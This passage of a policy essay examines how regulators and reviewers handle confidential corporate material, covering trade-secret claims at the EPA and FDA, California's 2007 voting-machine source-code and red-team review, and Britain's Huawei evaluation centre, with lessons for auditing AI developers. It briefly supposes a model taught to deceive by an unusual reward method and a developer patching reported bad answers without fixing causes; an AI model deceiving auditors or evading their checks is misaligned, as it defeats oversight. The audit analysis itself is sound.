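Firms make many secrecy claims because nobody checks most of them when they arrive. Rowe cites a *Washington Post* report that 95 per cent of the notices companies sent to the government about new chemicals asked for some secrecy. A long notice would count even if only one figure in it was confidential, so the percentage does not measure how many claims were unjustified. But the EPA had accepted some claims even for chemicals whose identities were already public, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In January 2010 the EPA announced that it would start rejecting claims that concealed the identity of certain chemicals that might threaten human health.

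A regulator can end up defending the secrecy of information it doesn't have. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Browner* describes a case in which campaigners asked for the names of the inert ingredients in several weedkillers, meaning everything except the active chemical. The court found nothing to disclose for two ingredients of a product called Weedone-LV4, because the confidential formula in the EPA's files left out the common name of one and identified the other only by its trade name. Like the domain-name records that named a proxy service instead of the owner, the filing lacked the fact that mattered, and outsiders discovered this only because they went to court.

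The court also found that the EPA had not shown that naming the inert ingredients of another weedkiller, Aatrex 80W, would hurt its manufacturer's competitive position. Campaigners would probably struggle to win a freedom-of-information case on that ground today, because after Argus Leader a firm no longer has to show competitive harm.

*An Environmental FOIA*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that US environmental laws let trade secrecy override the public's interest in knowing about pollution and health. It recommends a separate disclosure law modelled on Britain's Environmental Information Regulations. Rowe makes a similar complaint about medicine, saying that the FDA kept secret a reported 42 per cent increase in the risk of heart attack with Avandia, a popular diabetes drug.

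Pesticide law divides a manufacturer's filing into secret and public parts. The manufacturer can keep its formula secret, but according to the text on OpenJurist, the public must have access to the aims, methods and results of safety and environmental tests. The EPA releases these studies to people who sign a statement that they do not represent a multinational business, so that competitors abroad cannot easily use them.

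A similar division could settle part of the argument between AI labs and evaluators over what reports may contain. The evaluator would publish what it tested, how it ran the tests, and what it found, while the developer kept its training methods secret. This would work less well if a secret training method caused the result, for instance if an unusual way of rewarding the model had taught it to deceive.

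When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends the company a letter explaining the deficiencies. It used to publish these letters only after it had approved the drug, but in September 2025 it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly. In April 2026 an anonymous drug company petitioned for advance notice and a chance to respond, claiming that the agency had already released confidential details of clinical data. The FDA has since asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the deficiencies, arguing that other companies could then avoid repeating them.

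That benefit is a problem for the company that paid for the failed work. Rowe points out that trade-secret law protects knowledge of what does not work because a competitor who has it can skip the same expensive mistakes. The same goes for AI developers' records of failed training runs. A regulator would have to decide whether the danger that others might repeat an error justified disclosing knowledge the company had paid to discover.

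### Does weak protection make firms less candid?

Firms and their lawyers reply that companies will stop sharing secrets with regulators who cannot keep them. The FTC itself argued, in the lawsuit in which it exposed Whole Foods' secrets, that if competitors could read what firms gave it, "companies will be less willing to provide that information". Discussing a case in which plaintiffs received unredacted notices about new chemicals, a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, objects that the court's order offered no commercially satisfactory remedy if the information got out by accident.

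The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested only that the broader protection after *Argus Leader* could make some firms more willing to share. Testing this would require comparing what firms filed before and after the ruling, and even then the records would not show what firms held back.

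The argument also matters less where filing is compulsory. A pesticide manufacturer that withholds its formula cannot sell the product, and in the Monsanto case the Supreme Court reasoned that the company had willingly accepted disclosure in exchange for access to the market. But in 2002 an appeals court held that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies hand over their ingredient lists as a condition of selling cigarettes there.

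Candour matters more when officials don't know what to ask for. A pesticide regulator can demand a chemical formula by name. AI auditors depend more on a company's goodwill, because much of what they want is information they don't know exists, such as an abandoned experiment or an engineer's doubts about a result.

Rowe proposes a procedure for when a firm refuses to hand over material. The firm would first have to prove that the material is a trade secret and that disclosure would cause harm. The government would then have to show that it needs the material, and a judge would weigh that need against the harm and order no more disclosure than necessary. Her example is the event recorder in Toyota's cars, which only the company's special laptops could read. After Toyota recalled more than eight million vehicles in 2010 because of faulty acceleration, it agreed to lend the government some of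 these laptops. Investigators could then examine the data they needed without Toyota handing over the software behind it.

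## Source-code review of voting machines

American election officials relied largely on private laboratories to test each voting system and review its source code, whereas FDA officials read drug companies' files themselves. In 2007 California asked a group led by university researchers to examine three systems that had already passed the laboratories' tests, and the group found serious flaws in all three. Two sets of reviewers rarely get access to the same confidential material on different terms, so the case offers some evidence about which terms matter.

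### Laboratories paid by vendors

Route Fifty's *First labs get federal OK to certify voting equipment* (2007) reports that the National Association of State Election Directors originally accredited the laboratories, and that 39 states required certification under its programme. The vendors paid for the tests. The three testing firms, Ciber, Wyle Laboratories and SysTest, said their contracts with vendors bound them to secrecy, according to an August 2004 Associated Press story archived by Information Security News. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told lawmakers he found it "grotesque" that an organisation with such a heavy responsibility felt no obligation to explain what it was doing.

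In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, first issued in July 2003, the academics Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined source code from a widely used Diebold machine and reported serious security flaws. Of the four consulting firms that later investigated, most confirmed the technical findings, and one could not reproduce them but did not rule them out. The firms generally disagreed with the academics about how much the flaws mattered.

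The laboratories had also reviewed most of the code in two Diebold machines without thoroughly testing the scripts that ran on them. This gap was one reason for Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop's 2006 study for California, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*.

In July 2006 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that was taking over accreditation, sent an assessor to Ciber and Wyle in Huntsville, Alabama. Wyle tested the machines that voters used, and Ciber tested the software that sets up an election and adds up the results. Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, found that neither firm had done certain tests, because each expected the other to do them.

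Ciber did its testing in a small branch office that did not follow its own quality-control procedures. Its reports included so little about the tests that a reader could not tell whether Ciber had completed them. It had no standard test methods, and for each product it either wrote new tests or used ones the vendor had developed, so a vendor could influence what the laboratory looked for. An AI developer that supplied the tests for its own audit would have the same influence.

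This does not prove that vendors had captured the laboratory, because an overstretched laboratory could write thin reports without meaning to please anyone. The head of the practice told Freeman that Ciber's management did not allow staff enough time for quality control. But a vendor that mainly wants a certificate has little reason to pay for more thorough work, so it is hard to tell whether staff lacked time because vendors were paying for the reviews.

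In September 2006 the EAC told Ciber to develop standard tests and forbade it to rely on test plans suggested by a manufacturer, according to Wilkey (2007), in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*. The public learned of the problem in January 2007, after the November elections, when Drew (2007), in *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*, reported that the EAC had temporarily barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. A passage of the story quoted in Slashdot's *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing E-Voting Machines* (2007) adds that the EAC made the decision the previous summer but did not disclose the problem then.

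Ciber applied for interim accreditation but never received it. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) ended the application, according to its *Interim Accreditation*. Davidson (2007), who chaired the EAC, told state officials in June 2007 that Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff. Wyle, which had interim accreditation, had hired two of Ciber's employees, including the head of the testing practice that Freeman had criticised. According to the EAC, Ciber gained full accreditation in 2008 after a review that covered its conflict-of-interest policies and record-keeping.

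Under the new federal programme, vendors still chose a laboratory and paid it directly, because the EAC had no authority to collect money from vendors, as Route Fifty reported. In August 2008 federal assessors faulted SysTest, by then an accredited laboratory, for failing to document and validate its test methods, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008).

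### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State and chief elections officer, had promised as a candidate to overhaul the state's election technology. In 2007 she commissioned the University of California to run what she called a top-to-bottom review. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) divided the work into four parts:

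- **Documents.** Reviewers studied the manufacturers' manuals and earlier test reports, including those of the federal laboratories.
- **Source code.** Reviewers looked for weaknesses that could let someone change votes, results or audit logs, or stop people from voting.
- **Red teams.** These groups played the part of attackers and tried to tamper with working equipment.
- **Accessibility.** Experts assessed the machines with the help of volunteers with disabilities, who cast test votes.

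In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, David Wagner of UC Berkeley writes that he led the document and source-code reviews and Matt Bishop of UC Davis led the red-team and accessibility work. Teams working on the same system could share findings, so code reviewers could look into a weakness the red team suspected, and vice versa.

The state expected the review to cost $1.8 million, compared with about $450 million it had spent or set aside to upgrade voting equipment. Each system would cost about $262,000 to review. The vendor would pay half, and the state would pay the rest from federal election funds. Vendors were still paying for part of the work, but the state chose the reviewers and set their questions.

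California law let the state review a voting system at any time, at the vendor's expense. If a vendor refused, the state could start withdrawing approval of the system. Even so, only three of the eight systems due for review were reviewed, from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Vendors held back four that they did not expect any county to use after 1 January 2008, and another vendor missed the deadline, according to Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review*.

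### A locked room and six weeks

The team reviewing Sequoia's code worked in a small, windowless room on the Berkeley campus. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes a monitored alarm, a lock that the building's master key did not open, and a safe for the disk drives. The team's computers had no internet connection, and not even cleaners could enter the room. Blaze (2007) writes in *California voting systems code review now released* that the ventilation never quite worked and that whenever one person had a cold, the others eventually caught it.

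Most of the equipment was in Sacramento, where the red teams tested it in the state's secure rooms. Bishop's *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* (2007) required them to keep secret material on computers marked red and to use separate computers, marked green, for the internet. They could not take code or confidential documents out of the building. When the project ended, they had to shred or wipe what they had used. The source-code team also destroyed its copies on the day it delivered its report. That protected Sequoia, but the team could not go back to the code if the company disputed a finding.

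Every reviewer signed a non-disclosure agreement. Under the university's contract, they could not discuss the review's progress or findings until the state published the final report or until 45 days after they submitted it, whichever came first. The state could therefore delay the reviewers' account but could not suppress it just by withholding the report. A similar time limit would be very useful in an AI auditor's contract, since the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

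These precautions seem strong, although even a clean record among 42 reviewers would prove little about the risk.

The schedule, however, was tight. The Sequoia team started on 31 May, received the code on 7 June and finished on 20 July. The state was in a hurry because election law required it to give six months' notice before withdrawing approval, and California's presidential primary was on 5 February 2008.

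Sequoia's system had more than 800,000 lines of code. Blaze and colleagues estimate that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so reading all of it would take about 8,000 hours. Eight people working 40-hour weeks for six weeks have about 1,900 hours. Although the team was working around the clock by the end, it could not have read all the code.

The reviewers therefore concentrated on the parts of the system most likely to affect security. Once they had strong evidence that one part was open to a certain kind of tampering, they moved on to another. This is a sensible way to test whether a system is secure, but it cannot prove that it is. They warned that they were particularly unlikely to find a back door that a programmer had hidden, and that a manual review would be doing very well to catch even half the problems in a program.

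The reviewers also could not check that the code they read was the code that ran on election day, because the state had not given them everything they needed to build the program and compare it with the copies in use.

Some material arrived too late to help. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Schneier quotes Bishop's complaint that the red teams received various documents only on 13 July, a week before testing ended, and never received some useful software. Schneier feared that a vendor could learn to withhold its weakest code for a few weeks, and that the Secretary of State might then declare the system secure because it had survived rigorous testing. AI developers could stall in the same way if an auditor has a fixed end date. Starting the audit period only when the auditor has received everything would remove that advantage, although California could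 not have done this without missing the primary.

### What the reviewers found and published

The source-code reports differ in emphasis, but each describes more than a few isolated bugs. In the Sequoia report, Blaze and colleagues found that no software mechanism for transmitting results or installing updates was reliably protected against tampering. The encryption was easy to get around in every case they examined, and insiders could defeat the access controls on the central computers.

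The Diebold reviewers concluded that the software's technical controls could not guarantee a trustworthy election, according to extracts published by EFF. They thought the safest course was to re-engineer the system, because many of its faults came from its basic design and fixing them one at a time would probably not make it secure. Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, found that most parts of Hart's system trusted the others, so someone who took control of one could then take control of others. The system also did not adequately protect ballot secrecy. Minor changes could fix some of Hart's problems, but others might require a substantial redesign.

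Few of these flaws required unusual skill to find. Blaze was struck by their "utter banality" and could not explain how the systems had passed certification. Blaze and colleagues recognised some as weaknesses that consultants had described to Alameda County in 2006, and Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* reported that the companies had not fixed some problems found earlier. A confidential report to the vendor may have little effect if nobody else knows what the vendor has promised to fix.

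The reviewers split their findings between public and confidential documents. The public Sequoia report explains each type of weakness and its consequences, but uses numbered markers in place of file names, function names and line numbers, which are listed in a separate annex. Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of e-voting*, say that they had to word the public reports carefully to show how serious the problems were without giving attackers a "road map". The public versions were still detailed, and Blaze counted more than 300 pages by early August.

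This let the public read a harsh verdict and most of the reasons for it while the code stayed secret, much as pesticide law keeps formulas secret but makes safety studies public. A reviewer can explain what a fault allows without giving its line number.

The state released the reports in stages, which made them harder to judge. It published the red-team results in late July, and Bowen held a public hearing on 30 July. The source-code reports followed on 2 August, the day before her deadline, when the document reviews were still unpublished. Speakers at the hearing could therefore respond to the successful attacks but did not have the published analysis of why the machines were vulnerable.

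### Withdrawal and conditional approval

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and approved them again with conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, on one machine per polling place for voters with disabilities. Officials had to hand-count every ballot cast on them. Hart's touchscreens were exempt from the one-machine limit and the full hand count. All three vendors' systems had to meet new security and auditing rules, and their optical scanners, which read paper ballots, stayed in use.

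According to EFF, one condition required officials to reinstall the voting software before the February primary, using certified copies held by the federal testing laboratories. This partly made up for the reviewers' inability to check the installed software, because every county would then be running a known version. It did not prove that this version matched the source code the reviewers had read.

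Bowen completely withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus, which ES&S supplied to Los Angeles County, after the company failed to provide the information, equipment and money on time. ES&S had handed everything over by the time of her decision, and atsec, a commercial security laboratory, examined the code that October (atsec, *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review*, 2007). The state conditionally approved the system on 2 January 2008, according to the California Secretary of State. Schneier had at first written that vendors faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, but he added news of Bowen's decision the next day.

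Vendors had a reason to cooperate that they would not have had in a voluntary review, because officials could take their products off the market. That power was limited even in California, where officials needed machines for an election six months away and had few quick replacements. An AI regulator might also struggle to withdraw a model that many businesses already relied on, which is a reason to finish the audit before release.

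### Did the tests ignore election procedures?

Vendors criticised the red-team reports, and critics called the tests unrealistic because, in a real election, locks, seals and poll workers stand between an attacker and a machine. *Calif. tightens voting machine standards* (Lawrence, 2007) reports that Hart defended its equipment but promised to comply with Bowen's requirements.

Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams deliberately made no assumptions about procedural safeguards that vendors, the state or counties might have adopted to make up for weaknesses in the machines. They also assumed that an attacker knew the system thoroughly and had its source code, since insiders might leak it or someone might accidentally post it online. Blaze and colleagues thought that a sophisticated attacker could probably match or exceed their results without the code. If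 they were right, keeping the code secret protected the vendors' business much more than it protected elections.

Blaze replied that the red teams had not cheated, and that the source-code reports showed they had succeeded because the built-in security didn't work. His team's report added that designers seemed to have chosen many of the physical safeguards assuming that the software was much more secure than it was. A seal that is adequate for a well-protected machine may not be enough for one that somebody can alter after brief access.

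The critics still had a point, because the source-code teams did not examine how counties ran their elections. Blaze and colleagues accepted that local procedures heavily affected whether a flaw was a practical threat. The review showed that the machines' own security features could not protect them, but it did not estimate how likely anyone was to get past the people guarding the machines, or find that anyone had.

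Auditors of AI models will probably have the same argument with developers. A model that gives dangerous answers with its safety filters off may be much safer as customers use it, if the filters work and nobody steals the weights. An auditor could test the model with and without the filters and publish the results separately, which would be more useful than arguing over which test is realistic.

Ohio's review, known as EVEREST, gave more attention to procedures. According to the Ohio Secretary of State, it assessed configuration management, performance and operational controls as well as security, and a bipartisan group of election officials evaluated the test reports. The final report, dated 14 December 2007, was 334 pages long and covered ES&S, Hart and Premier (the new name for Diebold's voting business), according to a reading list by Lucas (2024). Ohio's reviewers could examine ES&S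 systems, which California's university teams never saw. Lucas notes that some findings also applied in Pennsylvania. One state's review can help others that use the same machines, but only if the first state publishes enough for them to recognise the problem.

### Why the second reviewers found more

Bishop and Wagner concluded from California's results that federal testing had repeatedly failed to detect flaws in voting systems. The evidence for this is strong, since the systems had passed that testing despite having these flaws. It is much harder to say why the laboratories missed them.

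Access to source code cannot be the whole explanation, because the laboratories had it too. The university teams were worse off in some ways. The Sequoia reviewers had very little access to actual voting machines and could not build the complete system. They did have the laboratories' reports and several earlier studies, from which they learned where to look.

The red teams also had a different task from the laboratories, which tested products against a federal standard. California told the teams to follow a 2005 federal resolution that called for open-ended research into vulnerabilities, including attacks by company insiders and well-funded adversaries. A machine can meet a standard and still be insecure if the standard leaves something out. Freeman found that even the laboratories' own checklist of requirements had significant omissions.

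The reviewers' skills and incentives also differed. The university group included some of the best-known specialists in computer security, such as Dan Wallach, who co-wrote the 2003 Diebold study. A laboratory might lose customers if it failed too many products, whereas an academic could gain a reputation by finding a serious flaw. That incentive could also lead academics to exaggerate, but the findings were consistent across three teams, so exaggeration is a poor explanation for the results as a whole.

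Time is the one difference that is difficult to judge, because the laboratories did not publish how many hours they spent. The comparison also leaves out the laboratories' successes, since the university teams would never have seen any fault that Ciber found and the vendor fixed before certification. The three systems were not a random sample of certified machines, because vendors had withheld others that they planned to retire.

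A fairer experiment would plant the same faults in several copies of a program and vary one condition at a time. Without one, the California review suggests only that reviewers with the source code can still miss obvious, serious flaws if they are checking a list, working from the vendor's tests or short of time. An auditor with full access to an AI model's weights could easily miss such flaws too if the company set the questions.

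### Voting-system reviews in 2026

Section 19200 of the California Elections Code still refers to the conditions that Bowen imposed after the 2007 review. The state kept its power to choose the reviewer. Its 2007 plan required vendors to deposit the expected cost of testing a new system, about $350,000 to $375,000, in a state-held account before testing began.

The California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 4.0) Staff Report* (2026) describes a review of a new version of the county's own voting system. The state hired SLI Compliance, a commercial laboratory, to review the source code and attack the system. SLI also built the program from the source code, and the state keeps and distributes that copy. Because of this "trusted build", the state knows which source code produced the program it gives to the county, a question that Blaze and colleagues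 had to leave open.

SLI's source-code review found 335 missing or incomplete explanatory comments, which broke a rule but posed no security risk, and one security weakness in a component from another company. Five days of attack testing in December 2025 found expired security certificates and some software without current security updates. These faults seem much less serious than those of 2007. The code may be better, or the review may have been less thorough. The published summary is not detailed enough to tell.

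The county promised to install the updates in its next release. In the meantime, the staff accepted in their report that keeping the system off the internet reduced the risk. They relied on that isolation, and on seals and rules about who handles the equipment, when they found the system safe from fraud or manipulation. Bishop's red teams had refused to take such safeguards for granted. Officials have to consider these safeguards when deciding whether to approve a system, but readers need to know how much the verdict depends on them.

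Other states now publish reviews that the laboratories of 2004 would have treated as confidential. New Mexico has posted Pro V&V's *DVS D Suite 5.17S VSTL Report* (2025), which describes the laboratory's tests of a Dominion system. The Texas attorney general appointed the computer scientist Andrew Appel to examine a newer Hart system, and the state published his report, which covers the machines' tamper-evident seals, among other topics.

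Complaints about secrecy continue. In July 2026 the campaign group Free Speech For People (2026) highlighted a newly released report from the US government's cybersecurity agency on weaknesses in election systems. The group said the released documents contained no evidence of vote manipulation in 2020, but that the agency partly blamed the weaknesses on vendors' lack of transparency.

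## Standing code-inspection centres: Huawei, TikTok and others

California's reviewers had six weeks with the voting-machine code and then destroyed their copies. Britain, by contrast, set up a permanent review of Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in Britain's phone and broadband networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010, and its staff spent years looking for security faults in Huawei's code and equipment. A supervising board published a report on the centre every year from 2015 to 2021, so outsiders can follow what happened when the same reviewers repeatedly examined one company's secrets.

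### A reviewer that Huawei owned

Huawei owned the centre and employed the reviewers. Oliver Dowden, then the minister in charge of telecoms, said this was "to protect the intellectual property of Huawei", Verdict reported. British reviewers could read the code without Huawei giving a copy to another organisation.

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether a centre staffed by Huawei could be independent enough of the company's headquarters. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, or, failing that, closer supervision and more government involvement in hiring, according to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The staff stayed with Huawei, and a board began supervising them in 2014. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) includes terms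 of reference that show how Huawei and the state shared control.

| Part of the arrangement | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Ownership and budget | Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ led them |
| Security clearances | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, sponsored them |
| Choice of products | Network operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities, and the NCSC approved the programme |
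| Supervision | A board with the NCSC's chief executive as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy |
| Yearly check on independence | Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, at the government's expense |

Besides the deputy chair, Huawei had two seats on the board, and the centre's managing director had another. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Huawei could therefore argue against a damaging conclusion but not block it. The company also had a say in who audited the centre's independence, because both the chair and the deputy chair had to approve the auditor.

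### What 39 people could examine

The reviewers needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Six people resigned in 2019, and staff numbers fell as low as 34 before ending the year at 39, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). An AI auditing body with similar rules would also be slow to replace people who left.

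In 2019 the centre evaluated 42 individual products and four networks run by operators, and produced eight reports on particular problems. The evaluations averaged less than one staff-year each. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and at the 2019 rate it could have covered 84 products in that time. In 2020, when the pandemic limited how many people could enter the secure building, it evaluated 24 products and five networks.

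The analysts could not have read all this code themselves, so they relied on software that scanned whole products. Huawei added to the work by supplying different versions to different customers. Four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on findings from reviewers abroad. An AI developer that gave each large customer its own variant of a model would create the same problem for auditors.

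Outsiders can't tell exactly what the centre evaluated. When asked about 5G equipment, a minister said that details of what the centre had and had not evaluated were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers.

From 2012 the centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so Huawei could not tone it down before the government saw it. If a fault was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. An AI auditor could likewise send its findings to a regulator and the developer at the same time, even if the public version had to wait for redactions.

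### The verdicts

In 2016 the board judged that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks of using Huawei's equipment. In 2018, for the first time, it could not give this assurance, according to Telecoms Tech News (2019). IT Pro's *UK gov* reported that the board offered only "limited assurance" that year. The board reached the same verdict in 2019 and 2020.

The 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called it the most detailed public expression of concern about the security of Huawei's products by any national government to date. In 2021 the board found no overall improvement in quality over the previous year.

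Huawei's own employees had gathered the evidence for these verdicts. The board, which included Huawei representatives, unanimously approved the 2020 and 2021 reports and published them without a confidential annex. The company had a strong reason to cooperate, because the government made the use of Huawei equipment in British networks depend partly on the centre's work.

Many of the faults were basic. The HCSEC Oversight Board listed default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors in software that anyone on the network could reach. Some of the code also disguised unsafe functions, which copy data without checking that it will fit. Huawei's guidelines called for safe versions that check, but some of its code redefined a safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe version. A reviewer searching for the unsafe names could have missed this. The NCSC concluded that some developers might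 be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

The centre reported many more faults in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the increase to better reviewing and a few particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. If the reviewing improved, the centre probably missed some of these faults in earlier years. A rising count of faults is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the reviewers looked.

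### Repairs that did not last

Many Huawei products ran on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. Huawei had not noticed the problem until the NCSC pointed it out, and another 18 months passed before anyone began updating the networks. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do. The oversight board thought this progress remarkable during a pandemic, because engineers often had to visit the equipment in person.

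A more urgent case began in 2019, when the centre found critical faults in equipment for fixed-line networks. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei patched the faults on time, but its patch added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. The NCSC also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, and Huawei rewrote some of it. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all the faults the centre had reported in this equipment.

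Huawei could therefore fix individual faults under pressure, but it kept producing similar ones. In 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. At the end of 2019 the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan for the money, and the board's remit did not include formal oversight of the programme.

In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said that the discovery of these problems showed the oversight model was working properly. The NCSC later made the same argument. The argument is fair with respect to detection, but one of the board's four objectives for the centre was to help Huawei improve its engineering, and the centre had little success with that. AI auditors could be similarly disappointed if a developer trained its model to avoid each bad answer they reported without fixing the cause.

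### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre's findings applied to British networks only if the code it read was the code that ran in them. The way to check this is to establish binary equivalence, the link between source code and program that California's reviewers had been unable to test. It takes several steps:

1. The vendor supplies the source code and everything needed to build it, including the exact compiler, settings and outside libraries.
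2. The reviewers build the program themselves.
3. They obtain the program installed in the network and calculate a hash of each copy.
4. If the hashes match, the two programs are almost certainly identical. If they don't, the reviewers compare the files in detail and account for every difference.
5. They repeat the process for each new version.

The fourth step can take a long time because changing one character changes the whole hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause is trivial or serious. Folder names, digital signatures and build dates can all cause harmless mismatches, as build dates did with the music player aTunes. A vendor can avoid most of these mismatches by designing its build process to give the same result every time. The NCSC wanted Huawei to make such "repeatable builds" routine, according to IT Pro.

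The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 but could not, because the reviewers did not have the full source code of the products in use. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought and sending that to Banbury. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply the full code, along with the build environments, and appears to have done so from 2017.

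The centre then matched one product, and by the end of 2019 it had verified eight builds. In 2020 Huawei provided eight more that met the NCSC's requirements, and committed to binary equivalence for all official releases to British operators from that December. But in its 2020 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that this approach would last.

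When the board gave its reassuring verdict in 2016, nobody had shown that the code in Banbury was the same as the code in British networks. The reviewers were skilled and had high clearances, but neither their skill nor their clearances would have revealed what headquarters had left out.

The hashes will match even if a compiler supplied by the vendor secretly inserts a back door into both copies. To catch it, the reviewers would need to use a compiler from another source or inspect the finished program. A match also doesn't verify the hardware, which became a larger concern when American sanctions made Huawei replace components.

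The first part of the problem is easier for an AI model, because auditors can hash the weights without building anything. But a matching file on the developer's server does not prove that the developer uses that file to answer customers' prompts. Proving that would take something like attestation, in which the hardware issues cryptographic evidence of what it is running.

### How independent the centre was

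Ernst & Young examined whether Huawei could unduly influence the centre's budget, staffing, purchases, plans or reports. Its audits did not cover the quality of the technical work, physical access to the building or access to the computers. They are useful evidence about the centre's independence, but they provide no evidence about whether Huawei's code was kept secure in Banbury.

The auditors found mostly small problems. In 2019 they found that Huawei had received three reports of low-impact faults before the NCSC or the operators did, and the centre changed its system to prevent this. Late deliveries were harder to fix. In 2019 Huawei missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one late delivery delayed a review. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests.

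The centre's managing director controlled its money, staff and purchases under a letter of authority from Huawei, the centre's owner. The letter expired on 20 December 2020 and its replacement arrived late. The gap seems to have done no harm, but it shows that the centre's independence depended partly on Huawei renewing the letter.

The HCSEC Oversight Board made a more serious complaint in 2021. A "contractual matter", linked to uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill, had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. The board did not publish the details, but insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly restrict that choice.

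Huawei's ownership also exposed the centre to US trade restrictions. In 2019 the US government put Huawei, and later its British subsidiary, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies. The centre was legally part of that subsidiary, so it struggled to get some of the tools it needed to test Huawei's products. In November 2020 it moved to a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, that existed only to hold the centre and was not on the list.

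### The 5G ban and the centre after 2021

In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions, the UK government announced that Huawei equipment would have to leave Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC feared that the tighter sanctions would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some products. In October 2022 ministers legally required 35 telecoms companies to remove the equipment. The government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the board's criticisms from 2018 to 2021 among the reasons.

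Another reason was that China could require Huawei or its employees to put hidden functions into equipment. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it knew about. But the centre could not have settled the concern, because reading current code does not show what a government might order a company to add later.

The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) records and rejects Huawei's objection that ministers had no evidence that its products were worse than those of its rivals, which had received less scrutiny. Huawei had a point about the evidence. In 2020 the NCSC said that Huawei was the only supplier for which it had agreed a special arrangement of this kind, so no comparable public record existed for other vendors. Yet the direction required remaining Huawei equipment to be at least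 comparable in quality and security to other vendors' equipment, which is difficult to judge when only Huawei's has been examined closely. The first AI developer to accept deep audits could also look worse than rivals that refused, so it would be fairer to audit all developers to the same standard.

Under the direction, from April 2023 operators could use the Huawei equipment that was still legal, and install updates to it, only after an evaluation. The centre would carry out these evaluations unless ministers decided on an alternative. Operators worried that this would delay emergency repairs, so the government let them install critical patches before evaluation, provided that they reduced any new risk as far as they reasonably could and ministers agreed to the patches' continued use. A rule for AI audits would need a similar exception, since a developer might have to correct a dangerous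 model within hours.

The public learned much less about the centre after 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that work in Banbury continued, but that no further annual report had appeared almost two years later. It cited a *Telegraph* story that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. In June 2024 the government said that the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The public therefore lost its regular account of whether the centre was independent, even though the 2022 direction had made the centre the default safeguard.

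Future decisions about suppliers may be even more secretive. In August 2026 UK ministers proposed powers, adapted from those they used against Huawei, to ban suppliers from critical sectors such as energy and health. The ministers would not have to name a banned supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*.

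### TikTok and code too large to read

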